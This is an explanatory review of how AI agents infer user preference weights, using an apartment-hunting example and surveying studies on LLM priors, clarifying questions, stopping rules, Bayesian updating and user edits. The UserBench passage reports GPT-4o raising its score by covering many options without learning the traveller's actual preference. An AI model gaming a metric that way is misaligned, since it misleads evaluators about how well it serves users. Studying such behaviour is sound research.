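A new service has no earlier renters to learn from. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets a starting estimate by asking a language model about trade-offs in everyday units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. The answer becomes the centre of a prior, which a statistical model updates as the person makes choices. For the renter, a guess of $20 a month per minute of commuting would weight the rent and commute ranges equally, because the 40-minute commute range would be worth $800 a month, the same as the full rent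 range.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on choices by real people, 100 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets came from surveys with hypothetical options and one from records of actual trips in London. They used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, as the language model. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, the new prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior with no information.

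The 40-point gain on the London trips is less impressive than it looks because the uninformed prior was right only 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing at random among the four modes of transport. The language model's prior was right 62% of the time, and a prior fitted to the choices of more than a thousand other Londoners was right 78%.

Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a company would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, it would need between about 6 and 40 people. On plain accuracy it would need at most about 6, except for choices of beer, where it would need about 65. On three datasets, a single observed choice eliminated the model's accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior. Asking a language model is therefore a cheap way to start, but a small survey soon does better.

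The prior was one to four points more accurate without personal details such as age and income on four of the seven datasets. The language model's stated ranges were also far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold before the prior learned from new choices as fast as one with a fixed, wide spread. Having Qwen3-32B predict the next choice directly from the person's past choices was never significantly better than the statistical update, and was up to 18 points worse. That agrees with the result from OPEN, although a stronger language model might narrow the gap.

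An agent can also become overconfident by misreading a user's opening message. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a similar problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. If the robot treats this neglect as a preference, it uses its first questions to correct the mistake. The researchers reset the robot's estimate for the neglected features to complete uncertainty, so the most informative questions were about those features. They also told people what to focus on when comparing two movements.

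In simulation, the reset beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the reset and the explanations each helped, and they worked best together. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't assume that a renter who writes only about rent doesn't care about the commute. It should ask, though drawing the renter's attention to the commute may also lead them to overstate its importance.

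### What language models draw out unaided

Chatbots without a statistical model have to choose their own questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older chatbots: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o played users with hidden preferences and judged the results. In the tasks about personal preferences, a model could ask up to ten questions and wrote a new draft after each answer. It succeeded as soon as a draft satisfied every hidden preference, so it never had to decide when to stop.

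Tsaknakis and colleagues reported success rates of 32 to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions, but about half the time or less on shopping.

Success rates depended heavily on how the simulated user behaved. Normally the user answered only what the model asked. In a variant of the summarising task, the user saw a draft at every turn and could comment on it instead of answering. Across three kinds of text, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64–80% to 98–100%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 67–80% to 80–98%. Users in the variant could volunteer information and also had a draft to react to, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. An agent can't control how much a renter volunteers, but it can show them a provisional choice of apartment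 and ask what is wrong with it.

The order of questions mattered as well. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, type of restaurant and then dietary restrictions, so it learned about the spicy food from its third question. Qwen2.5 asked about cuisine, regions, regional dishes and festivals first, and found out only from its fifth. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a small model to start with general questions. They removed details from complete profiles of film tastes, starting with the most specific, and taught the model to ask for them in reverse order. They too tested the model on simulated users.

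In *When and How to Ask* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, 2026), 328 people chose between possible replies by a recommendation system in eight scenarios. When the user's wishes were still vague, people mostly preferred questions about attributes, such as a film's genre. As the wishes became more concrete, they increasingly preferred to compare actual items. These preferences don't show which questions lead to better predictions.

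In Qian, Liu and colleagues' *UserBench* (2025), simulated travellers only hint at what they want. One who prefers direct flights might mention having a packed schedule. Qian and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When each model could give only one answer per part of the trip, Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences, but only 34% of them. Of that 34%, 26 percentage points came from its own questions and 8 from hints the simulator gave when the conversation stalled.

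GPT-4o could score higher by covering more of the options instead of learning which one the traveller wanted. When models could submit several answers for each part of the trip, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, while the share of preferences it drew out fell from 27% to 15%. Allowing longer conversations did not reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may be a poor guide to current ones.

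### When another question is worth asking

Expected information gain can rank questions, but an agent also needs to know whether the best one is worth asking. That depends on whether an answer could change its choice. Without asking, the agent picks apartment B, which has an average score of 0.525. If it asks the trade-off question and the renter says yes, it switches to A, which averages 0.523 among renters who would say yes. If the renter says no, it stays with B, which averages 0.583 among those who would say no. Weighting these averages by the chance of each answer gives 0.550, so the question is worth 0.025. Knowing for certain which kind of renter it had would be worth 0.05.

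The question about cooking is worth exactly nothing, because neither answer takes the probability of rent-first past the two-thirds threshold.

Suppose the agent has a second trade-off question that separates the two kinds of renter as well as the first does. If the renter said no to the first, the probability of rent-first is 0.11, and a yes to the second would raise it only to 0.36. The agent would pick B either way, so it should stop. If the renter said yes to the first, a no to the second would lower the probability from 0.82 to 0.36 and switch the choice back to B. In that case the second question is worth 0.021, almost as much as the first.

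A stopping rule based only on information wouldn't account for this. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that stops when the best remaining question offers less than a set fraction of the information that the best question offered at the start. This is better than asking a fixed number of questions, because some people's preferences become clear after fewer questions. But after the renter's first no, the second trade-off question still offers 0.16 bits, or 40% of the original 0.40. With a threshold of 25%, the agent would ask it even though the answer couldn't change the agent's choice.

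Looking only one question ahead can make an agent stop too soon. After a no, two yeses would raise the probability of rent-first to 0.72, which is enough to favour A. But that outcome is unlikely and A's lead would be small, so asking up to two more questions is worth only 0.002.

The agent has to weigh these values against the burden on the renter, which varies with the question and the person. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built simulated users with 20 preferences about how an agent should interact with them, including one who wants no questions. They trained an agent for programming and web research, penalizing it for questions that users couldn't answer or would have to look into. An apartment agent can reasonably ask how long a commute the renter would tolerate, but it shouldn't ask how often the trains run, because it can look that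 up.

Without the penalties, the agent asked more and more of these burdensome questions as training went on. With the penalties, it learned to ask almost every time instructions were vague and much less often when they were precise.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained agent, its untrained version or GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. They often said that GPT-5 and the untrained version asked too few. Some still found the trained agent's questions excessive or generic. Despite its training, it also asked real people more high-effort questions than the other two did, so the simulated users evidently did not reflect what people find tiresome.

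### Asking, loosening a requirement or acting

Sometimes the agent can act without knowing the weights. An apartment the same size as A and B, at $1,300 with a 20-minute commute, would beat both for either kind of renter. At other times no question will help. Suppose the renter will pay at most $1,500 and commute at most 30 minutes. A's commute is 15 minutes too long and B is $300 too expensive, so the agent has to propose loosening one of the limits.

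The weights can help the agent decide which limit to suggest raising. At $12 a month per minute, the rent-first renter would lose $180 worth of time by accepting A's longer commute, which is better than paying $300 more in rent. At $60 per minute, the commute-first renter would lose $900 worth, so the agent should suggest raising the rent limit.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell these situations apart. A model should act if at least one option is acceptable under every possibility the user has left open. It should ask if every possibility has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them. If nothing meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. The 4,320 tasks covered apartment choice, meeting scheduling and two kinds of matching problem. They came in nearly identical pairs,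 with one task where the model should act and one where it should ask or propose a change. Exact algorithms determined the correct decisions, and the study used no simulated users.

GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 93% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 in 87%. Their main error was intervening when they should simply have acted, which GPT-6 Astra did in 14% of such tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%. When the task called for a question or a change, GPT-6 Astra failed to choose the right one in only 1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 4%. The 2025 models in UserBench instead asked too few useful questions, though those tests involved hints in conversation, while these tasks set out all the facts. Apartment choice was among the easier problems.

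Li and colleagues made the instructions clearer on half of the tasks by specifying exactly what an answer should contain and asking for supporting evidence, such as the acceptable options under each possibility. This raised accuracy from 93 to 98% for GPT-6 Astra and from 86 to 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. An apartment agent could similarly list the best apartment for each candidate set of weights before asking the renter anything.

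Li and colleagues' rule is stricter than calculating what a question is worth, because it ignores how likely each possibility is. After the renter answers no to the first trade-off question, A would still be the better choice if the renter were rent-first, so an agent following the rule keeps asking. An agent that weighs the probabilities stops and picks B, accepting an 11% chance that A would have been better. For a rent-first renter, that mistake would lower utility by 0.10, the same as paying $160 a month more in rent.

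## Turning wording into estimated weights

Even a good question gets an answer in words, which the agent has to turn into weights. The renter might write, "The rent is fine, but I couldn't do that commute every day." The commute clearly matters more to them than the rent, but how much more depends on which apartment they were looking at, what they mean by "fine" and "couldn't", and what other renters would have written in their place.

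### What each kind of remark shows

An explicit ranking is the clearest cue, but it doesn't determine the weights. If the renter puts the commute first, rent second and size third, the commute's weight could be anything from just over a third to nearly 1. If every set of weights in that order is equally likely, the averages are 0.61 for the commute, 0.28 for rent and 0.11 for size. The agent can start from those averages, but the ranking itself implies only that a minute of commuting is worth more than $20 a month to the renter, and even that assumes the renter had the real range of apartments in mind.

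An offer to trade one thing for another is more informative. If the renter says "I'd pay $200 more to save ten minutes", a minute is worth at least $20 to them, so the commute's weight is at least as large as rent's. If they add "but not $400", a minute is worth less than $40, so the commute's weight is less than twice rent's.

Conditional acceptance is harder to use. "Forty-five minutes is fine if the rent is under $1,300" describes one acceptable combination, but the agent doesn't know how good an apartment has to be overall before the renter would accept it. If the renter also says that 30 minutes would be fine up to $1,500, they are treating 15 minutes as worth about $200, or $13 a minute.

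If a user rejects an apartment without saying why, the system learns that the apartment falls short, but not in what respect. A rejection with a reason is more informative, though the reason may be only the most obvious of several.

Intensity words such as "slightly" suggest an amount without giving one. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, turns them into numbers. The model was told that architects should spend more time on innovation, with one of ten intensity words before "more", and had to set a percentage. The ten words produced only five typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, "moderately" to 45%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" to 70%. Tabach didn't test the instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may be the model's default.

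When the instruction also gave the current percentage, the choice of word mattered most if that percentage was low. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. From 89%, the weaker words led to small increases, but with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" the model left the percentage unchanged in all 30 runs. If an agent adjusts the commute's weight whenever the renter asks for "a bit" more or less, the result may depend more on the weight already stored than on the renter's words, though it makes sense to change less when there is less room. Tabach tested one model and no people, so people may distinguish these words just as poorly.

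Hedges are ambiguous in another way. "I think I'd like more space" could mean that the renter is unsure, has only a weak preference, or is being polite. Language models can judge how sure someone sounds. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a group of models scored how confident statements sounded, and their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85. But confidence doesn't show how strong a preference is, since someone can be certain that they would only slightly prefer a balcony. If the renter sounds unsure, the agent should consider a wider range of weights for size instead of lowering the weight.

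### Words like "cosy"

Some words don't correspond to anything on the agent's list. A renter who asks for somewhere "cosy" might want warm light, an older building, a quiet street or a smaller home. No positive weight on size can represent a wish for a smaller home, because the size scale gives the largest apartment the highest score.

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such qualities soft attributes and define softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid readings. They studied descriptions of school essays, where words like "originality" raise the same problem. In their first study, 62 people wrote down how they would interpret or measure some descriptions and rated the softness of others. Descriptions that drew more distinct interpretations also got higher average softness ratings (correlation 0.73). Individual ratings agreed much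 less, and the two coders who grouped the interpretations often disagreed about which ones meant the same thing.

Holter and colleagues also estimated softness automatically. A language model writes ten readings of a description, each specific enough to apply to an essay, and a program calculates how many effectively different readings there are. The result ranges from roughly one, if all ten are paraphrases, to ten, if they are unrelated ideas. The estimates correlated at 0.74 with people's average ratings. An agent could use the same method on "cosy" to decide whether to ask what the renter means.

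But asking for clarification doesn't reliably make a description more precise. The researchers built their measure into a tool called AttriFy, which asks follow-up questions while a description is very soft and writes code to score essays once the description is specific enough. In a second study, 32 people spent 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 with an ordinary chatbot that could write the same kind of code. They rated the two about equally for helping them express what they meant. In AttriFy, the softness estimate rose after 46% of follow-up answers and fell after 48%. One participant explained "strong reasoning" by asking for empirical evidence, credible sources and findings that fit together. Each of these details was itself open to interpretation, and the estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100.

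Participants accepted about 90% of the scoring rules the two tools proposed. Yet 63% of the rules relied on fixed word lists, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of the essays in a sample. Similarly, a renter might approve a reasonable-sounding rule for "cosy" that only searches listings for words such as "charming", and so mostly measures landlords' word choice.

### Updating on one remark

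Suppose the agent considers three sets of weights equally likely, and the renter makes the remark about rent and commuting after seeing apartment A ($1,400 rent, 45-minute commute). For each set, the agent needs a likelihood, the probability that a renter with those weights would say this about this apartment. The likelihoods below are illustrative. A real agent would have to estimate them from past conversations or rely on a language model's guesses.

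| Renter | Weights for rent, commute, size | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-first | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Commute-first | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.7 |
| Size-first | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |

The posterior is each product divided by the sum of all three. It equals the likelihood here only because the priors are equal and the likelihoods happen to add up to 1. To get the expected weights, the agent averages the three sets using the posterior probabilities:

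- Rent: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.35
- Commute: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50
- Size: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

Before the remark, the expected weights were 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27, and apartments A and B tied at 0.50. B now leads 0.54 to 0.46.

Because utility is a weighted sum, scoring an apartment with the expected weights gives the same result as averaging its score over the three possible renters. The agent therefore needs only the expected weights to choose an apartment. It should still keep the three probabilities to update them after the next remark and to decide whether another question is worth asking.

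### The apartment behind the remark

The likelihoods for the same remark depend on the apartment. Suppose the renter had been looking at one that costs $1,200 with a 55-minute commute, the best rent and the worst commute on the list. Most renters would be happy with that rent and unhappy with that commute, so the likelihoods might be 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The expected weights would then be 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, with the commute only slightly ahead. If the apartment had cost $1,900 with a 25-minute commute, the remark would be much stronger evidence, since few people would accept that rent and reject that commute unless commuting mattered a great deal to them. An agent that records only "cares most about the commute" can't distinguish between these cases.

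Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built this dependence into a model in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. In their example, a customer chooses an expensive flight by saying "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The choice alone might suggest that the customer likes expensive flights, but the wording suggests that the airline mattered and that the customer may still prefer cheap flights when the airline is the same.

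Their model assumes that people choose words partly to point out the option they want now and partly to describe what they like in general:

P(words | weights, options) = k·P_choice(words | weights, options) + (1 − k)·P_description(words | weights)

P_choice is the probability of the words if the speaker only wants to identify the best option on offer. P_description is their probability if the speaker only wants to describe their preferences. The number k, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.5, determines how much the first aim counts. The combined probability serves as the likelihood in a Bayesian update like the one above.

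To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired people online for a flight-booking game. One player saw eight weights for features such as price and airline, and told the other which of three flights to book. Real people wrote the messages, but the researchers had assigned the weights, so nobody was describing their own preferences. The researchers then generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and checked how often the inferred weights led to the right choice.

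| Evidence used | Right flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the words pointed to | 52.8% |
| Only what the words said about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, and knowing three of the eight weights perfectly but nothing about the others would give 60.2%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the wording, and the choice of flight added a little. The test used the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best, so ordinary messages may be harder to interpret. In a later study, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), a language model turned flight descriptions from this game into lists of the features that mattered, so users didn't have to pick them from a full list.

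The game also shows why a repeated remark is weaker evidence than the first. Players tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, and often mentioned the same ones again in later rounds. Their wording therefore added less information as the game went on, while each new choice of flight still revealed something about all the features. If the renter repeats the complaint about commuting at the next apartment and the agent applies the same likelihoods again, the probability of commute-first rises from 0.70 to 0.91. That is too high, because someone with one main complaint will naturally repeat it.

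The order of remarks is probably weaker evidence. A renter who mentions rent first may just be following the order of the listing.

### When no weight is high enough

The renter may mean "couldn't" literally, perhaps because they have to collect a child by six and would never make it with a 45-minute commute. If the agent then finds apartment C, which costs $1,200, has 80 m² and is also 45 minutes away, the expected weights give it a score of 0.35 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.63. B scores 0.54, so the agent would recommend C despite the commute the renter has ruled out.

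The agent could raise the commute's weight to 0.6 and shrink the other two in proportion, which would put B ahead by 0.58 to 0.55. But it would value every minute at about $43 a month. It would pay over $200 more a month for a 15-minute commute than for a 20-minute one, even though this renter would be home in time either way. The agent needs a limit that removes apartments with long commutes before it adds up any scores.

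Treating an ordinary preference as a limit is also a mistake, because the agent would then hide apartment C from a renter who would love it. To tell the two apart, the agent can ask whether the renter would take apartment A if the rent were a few hundred dollars lower. Some discount should be enough if a short commute is only a preference, but no discount will be enough if the renter has to reach the child by six.

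### Letting a model write the weights

A language model can also skip the likelihoods and propose weights directly. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, tested two methods of choosing from a long list on the basis of one message from the user. In the first, LISTEN-U, the model writes and revises a utility function:

1. The model reads the message and a definition of each attribute, and proposes a set of weights.
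2. A program puts the attributes on a scale from 0 to 1, scores every option and finds the best.
3. The model sees that option in full, including its real price and any text description, then criticises it and revises the weights.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, up to 25 in the main tests.

The user adds nothing after the first message, so each revision depends on the model detecting a conflict between that message and the top-ranked option. For example, if apartment C ranks first, the model might flag the 45-minute commute and raise the commute's weight until B ranks first. That would solve the immediate problem but overvalue all other commuting minutes.

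The second method, LISTEN-T, is a tournament. The model picks the best option from each of 24 random batches of 32 options, then chooses a winner from those 24. It can respect a limit because it doesn't have to express the message as a weighted sum. But it produces no weights, so the agent can't use it to work out what a minute is worth or whether to ask another question. It can also miss good options. In the largest test, of 4,938 exam timetables, the batches could include at most 16% of them.

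The preferences came from real people, but very few of them. For each of four tasks (two flight searches, headphones and exam timetables), someone who had experience with it wrote a message and ranked 11 to 16 of the most relevant options. The LISTEN methods generally chose better-ranked options than picking at random, weighting all attributes equally or having the model rank the whole list at once. Jovine and colleagues didn't test the methods against a questionnaire or against asking the user to compare options, so the study can't show whether one message works better than these conventional approaches.

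Four other people were asked to choose based on the same messages. Some of their choices ranked very high on the original person's list, but many weren't on it at all. The messages could evidently be read in different ways, which limits how well any method can do with them.

LISTEN-U had trouble with the limits in the headphones message, which set a strict budget and required several features. When the researchers removed these limits, LISTEN-U improved significantly, while LISTEN-T did about equally well with both messages. To see why, they generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring headphones were among the 15, out of 77, that the person had ranked. This happened 5.5% of the time with the limits and 24.4% without them. Picking headphones at random would have succeeded 19% of the time, so random weights did worse than random picks when the limits were in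 place.

Jovine and colleagues name apartment hunting among the tasks still to be tested.

### From one message to many comparisons

Another approach is to have the language model compare options and leave the scoring to statistics. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every option an estimated score and a margin of error, on the assumption that similar options have similar scores. Each round has four steps:

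1. A program picks a few new options to try.
2. The language model asks the user questions, and the user answers in their own words.
3. Using everything the user has said so far, the language model goes through pairs of options and labels the one the user would prefer. Most of the tests used 64 pairs per round.
4. The program fits the Gaussian process to these labels and uses it to choose the next options, favouring those that look good or that it is still unsure about.

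The Gaussian process allows for wrong labels. It assumes that the probability of a label in favour of option y over option z is

Φ((g(y) − g(z)) / (√2·λ))

Here g is an option's score, λ is the amount of noise in the labels, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If apartment B's score is 0.10 higher than A's and λ is also 0.10, the formula gives a 76% chance of a label for B, so a single label for A is only mild evidence that the scores are wrong.

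Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten problems, such as designing a car body or making a room comfortable. It generally found better options than methods that learned from comparisons or exact scores. Its advantage was largest in the early rounds and shrank as the other methods accumulated data. One message per round worked at least as well as 8 to 16 comparisons. A sentence like "anything under 30 minutes is equally good" applies to the whole list, while a comparison covers only one pair.

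Labelling pairs also worked better than having the language model score each option. A language model's scores can be inconsistent even for the same user.

However, a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user instead of a real person, working from a written description of the true utility function. The same kind of model interpreted the answers. This makes messages look more useful than they probably are, since real people often haven't settled what they want and leave out things that matter to them. But the rival methods received error-free comparisons and scores, which real people wouldn't provide either.

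*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for university courses, again with simulated users. Each simulated student first filled in a standard form, making mistakes about as often as real students do. A language model then used one written description of the student's preferences to answer comparisons on the student's behalf. This raised the value of the courses the student received by 19.3%, compared with 14.2% when the student answered 20 comparisons themselves.

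The descriptions came from a language model that could see the student's exact preferences, so they were probably more complete than a real student's would be. The models' answers to the comparisons were far from perfect, though every model tested was right more than 71% of the time. A training method that tolerates wrong answers doubled the benefit. More comparisons can average out random errors, but not an error the model makes every time, such as treating a limit as a mild preference.

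### Ranking requirements by importance

If no apartment meets all of the renter's requirements, the agent has to suggest dropping one, preferably the one that matters least. Kurmaz (2026), in *AWARE-US*, compared three ways for a language model to work out which that is:

- **Local weighting:** the model asks about one requirement at a time and estimates its importance from that answer alone.
- **Global weighting:** the model reads the whole conversation and then divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements.
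- **Pairwise ranking:** the model compares every pair of requirements, in both orders, and ranks each requirement by how often it wins.

Kurmaz tested them on 122 car searches, with buyers simulated by a language model. Each buyer had hidden importance weights and a first-person description that GPT-5 wrote to match them. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two other methods ignored importance. One dropped the requirement whose removal left the fewest matching cars, as long as at least one remained. The other used a solver to find a change that made the search possible. In each cell of the table, the first figure is how often the agent dropped the right requirement and the second is how often it recommended the right car.

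| Method | Four requirements, only one worth dropping | Four requirements, any can go | Two requirements, either can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46%, 44% | 55%, 48% | 63%, 59% |
| Global weighting | 66%, 24% | 40%, 25% | 66%, 24% |
| Pairwise ranking | 49%, 17% | 13%, 10% | 49%, 22% |
| Fewest matches | 44%, 20% | 13%, 13% | 49%, 49% |
| Solver | 15%, 5% | 10%, 5% | 22%, 17% |

In the first column, "worth dropping" means that removing any other single requirement would still leave no cars.

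Global weighting was best at finding the requirement to drop in two of the three settings, but local weighting led to the right car most often in all three. This may be because the agent needs only the lowest weight to decide what to drop, but needs all the other weights to choose among the remaining cars. In the hardest setting, however, local weighting ended 34% of searches with no car to recommend. After further training on similar examples, local weighting led to the right car in 48% of a small set of new searches, up from 36%, and global weighting found the right requirement in 56%, up from 40%.

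Pairwise ranking did poorly in Kurmaz's system, although LILO succeeded with pairs. This is partly because the agent missed more of the buyer's requirements in the conversation when it used this method. Another possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that the two systems compare different things. LILO's model compares complete options, while Kurmaz's compares the importance of individual attributes, such as fuel economy and price, which is the kind of comparison Morton considers ill-formed.

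### Showing the user the translation

A weighted sum can't express every reasonable request. Suppose apartment D is the same size as A and B, costs $1,640 and has a 37-minute commute, so it scores 0.45 on both rent and commute. D is a sensible choice for a renter who wants to avoid doing badly on either, but no set of weights ranks it first. A wins whenever rent has the larger weight, B wins whenever commute has the larger weight, and both beat D when the weights are equal.

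In *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a system from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, a language model turns each request into settings for an optimisation program. These can be weights, but also a strict order of priority, target values or upper and lower limits. In a sample conversation about deliveries, the user asked for a balance between cost and speed, and the model set equal weights. When the user then wanted a delivery time of around 30 minutes, the model set a target. The resulting solution was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between, and the model limited the search to the range between the first two solutions. After each step, the system explained which settings it had used.

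Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two conventional methods. In one, the user gives a target value for every objective. In the other, the user looks at a solution and says which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the user in all the tests and could learn a solution's value only by submitting it for a score.

The simulated user looked at about 5 to 7 solutions on average with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with the other methods, but the final choices were not consistently better. ParetoChat came closest to the best possible solution on one of four types of problem when the user's preferences followed a weighted sum. It was furthest away on all four when they followed a curved function, in which improvements matter less as an objective gets closer to its best value. On one type of problem with three objectives,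 telling the simulated user to keep going for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found the best solution from 1 to 9 out of 30.

Ceyhan also tried the system on past data from the company's courier assignments. It sometimes treated a request for strict priority as a request for a large weight. In one city, the request to minimise delivery delay correctly led to a strict order of priority, but the next request, to minimise the time couriers spend travelling to pickups, led to a weighted sum. In another city, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay and got a weighted sum with a total delay of 288 minutes. Asking for the minimum again changed nothing. A third request raised the weight on delay from 0.8 to 0.9 and brought the total down to 285 minutes. The model set a strict priority only when the user named the technical method for it, and the total was still 285.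 The weighted sum with the 0.9 weight had already reached the lowest delay the program could find, but the user had no way of knowing that.

ParetoChat shows its settings, so a user who understands weighted sums can catch such mistakes, but most renters would find it easier to check a statement in everyday units. With the expected weights of 0.35 for rent and 0.50 for the commute, an apartment agent could tell the renter that it is treating each extra minute of commuting as equal to about $29 more in monthly rent, and that it has not ruled out 45-minute commutes.

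## Correcting the estimate with choices and user edits

After an agent tells the renter that it counts a minute of commuting as $29 a month, the renter can correct the figure, or leave it alone and choose between apartments. The agent can learn from either response. Corrections and choices have different weaknesses, so using both may work better than using either alone.

### What a choice leaves out

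Suppose the renter picks apartment B over A. B costs $400 a month more, but its commute is 20 minutes shorter and its street is quieter (B scores 0.8 for quiet and A scores 0.2). The renter may have wanted the shorter commute, the quiet or both. A statistical model given only this choice attributes it partly to each difference. It may even infer that the renter prefers higher rent, because B costs more.

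Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student liked Brown's small classes, and nobody would suggest that the student chose it because it comes first in the alphabet. But the standard statistical model of choice treats every difference between the schools as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

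A person's stated reason can show which difference mattered to them, but it rarely shows how much, and it may not match what they do. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, the correlation between stated and revealed weights ranged from 0.17 for one school attribute to 0.68 for another, so people's reports may be nearly useless for some objectives even if they are useful for others.

People also know more about their weights than about how they use them. Morris and colleagues asked participants whether they had taken particular shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. Their answers were only weakly related to the shortcuts their choices implied, with standardised coefficients of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. The agent should therefore probably take the renter more seriously when they say "rent matters more to me than that" than when they say "I weigh everything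 up".

### Putting names to the differences

Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that tells users what it has inferred from each choice and lets them correct it. It starts with a collection of options, such as 100 films. A language model converts each film's description into a list of 4,096 numbers, which capture how similar films are but mean nothing to a person. The system then looks for dimensions that people would recognise:

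1. A program picks 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. The model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into a short list of named dimensions, with a description of both ends of each. The ten for films include emotional depth, action intensity and humour.
4. The model compares pairs of options on each dimension, for example by judging which film has more action. A statistical model turns these judgments into scores.
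5. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores on each dimension.

Nobody has to list the objectives in advance, so for apartments this process might produce dimensions such as noise or natural light. It will still miss anything the language model doesn't generate as a reason, and the dimensions may reflect the model's biases.

After each choice, the system shows the user sentences about the three dimensions on which the two options differed most. Someone who picks a war film over a quiet drama might see "You love action intensity". In one version, the user confirms or removes each sentence. In the other, the user can change the verb to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" through "are indifferent to" to "love". The system preselects a level based on the choice, so a user who does nothing accepts it.

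### How the edits enter the calculation

Each level corresponds to a number, and a removed sentence counts as 0. For each dimension, the system averages these numbers over all the times the user saw a sentence about it. It then rescales the averages so that their overall size matches that of the estimate based on choices alone. The result, θ̄, is an estimate of the user's preferences based on the edits.

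The final estimate, θ, is the set of coefficients that makes this total as small as possible:

−Σ log σ((2y − 1)·(u·θ)) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²

- The first term measures how badly θ explains the choices. For each choice, u lists the differences between the two options on the named dimensions, and u·θ is the resulting difference in utility. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns this into a probability that the user picks the first option. The factor 2y − 1 is 1 if the user did pick it and −1 if not. The term is small when θ gives high probabilities to the choices the user made.
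- The second term penalises large coefficients, so that a handful of choices can't produce an extreme estimate. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.
- The third term penalises coefficients that differ from what the user's edits suggest. It acts as a prior centred on θ̄, and μ sets how much the system trusts the edits relative to the choices. With μ at 0, the edits have no effect.

The coefficients work like weights, except that they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. Suppose λ and μ are both 0.5 and the renter has made only one choice, picking B over A. The agent shows three sentences, saying that the renter likes short commutes, likes quiet streets and dislikes low rent. The renter confirms the first and removes the other two.

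| | Low rent | Short commute | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's score minus A's | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Estimate from the choice alone | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| What the edits suggest (θ̄) | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Estimate from both | −0.19 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

From the choice alone, the agent would infer that the renter cares most about quiet and likes paying more. The edits give the commute the largest coefficient and nearly halve the other two. The inferred preference for high rent remains because the system treats an edit as evidence to weigh against the choice, not as an instruction. This might reasonably annoy a renter who has explicitly denied liking high rent.

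### What the edits improved

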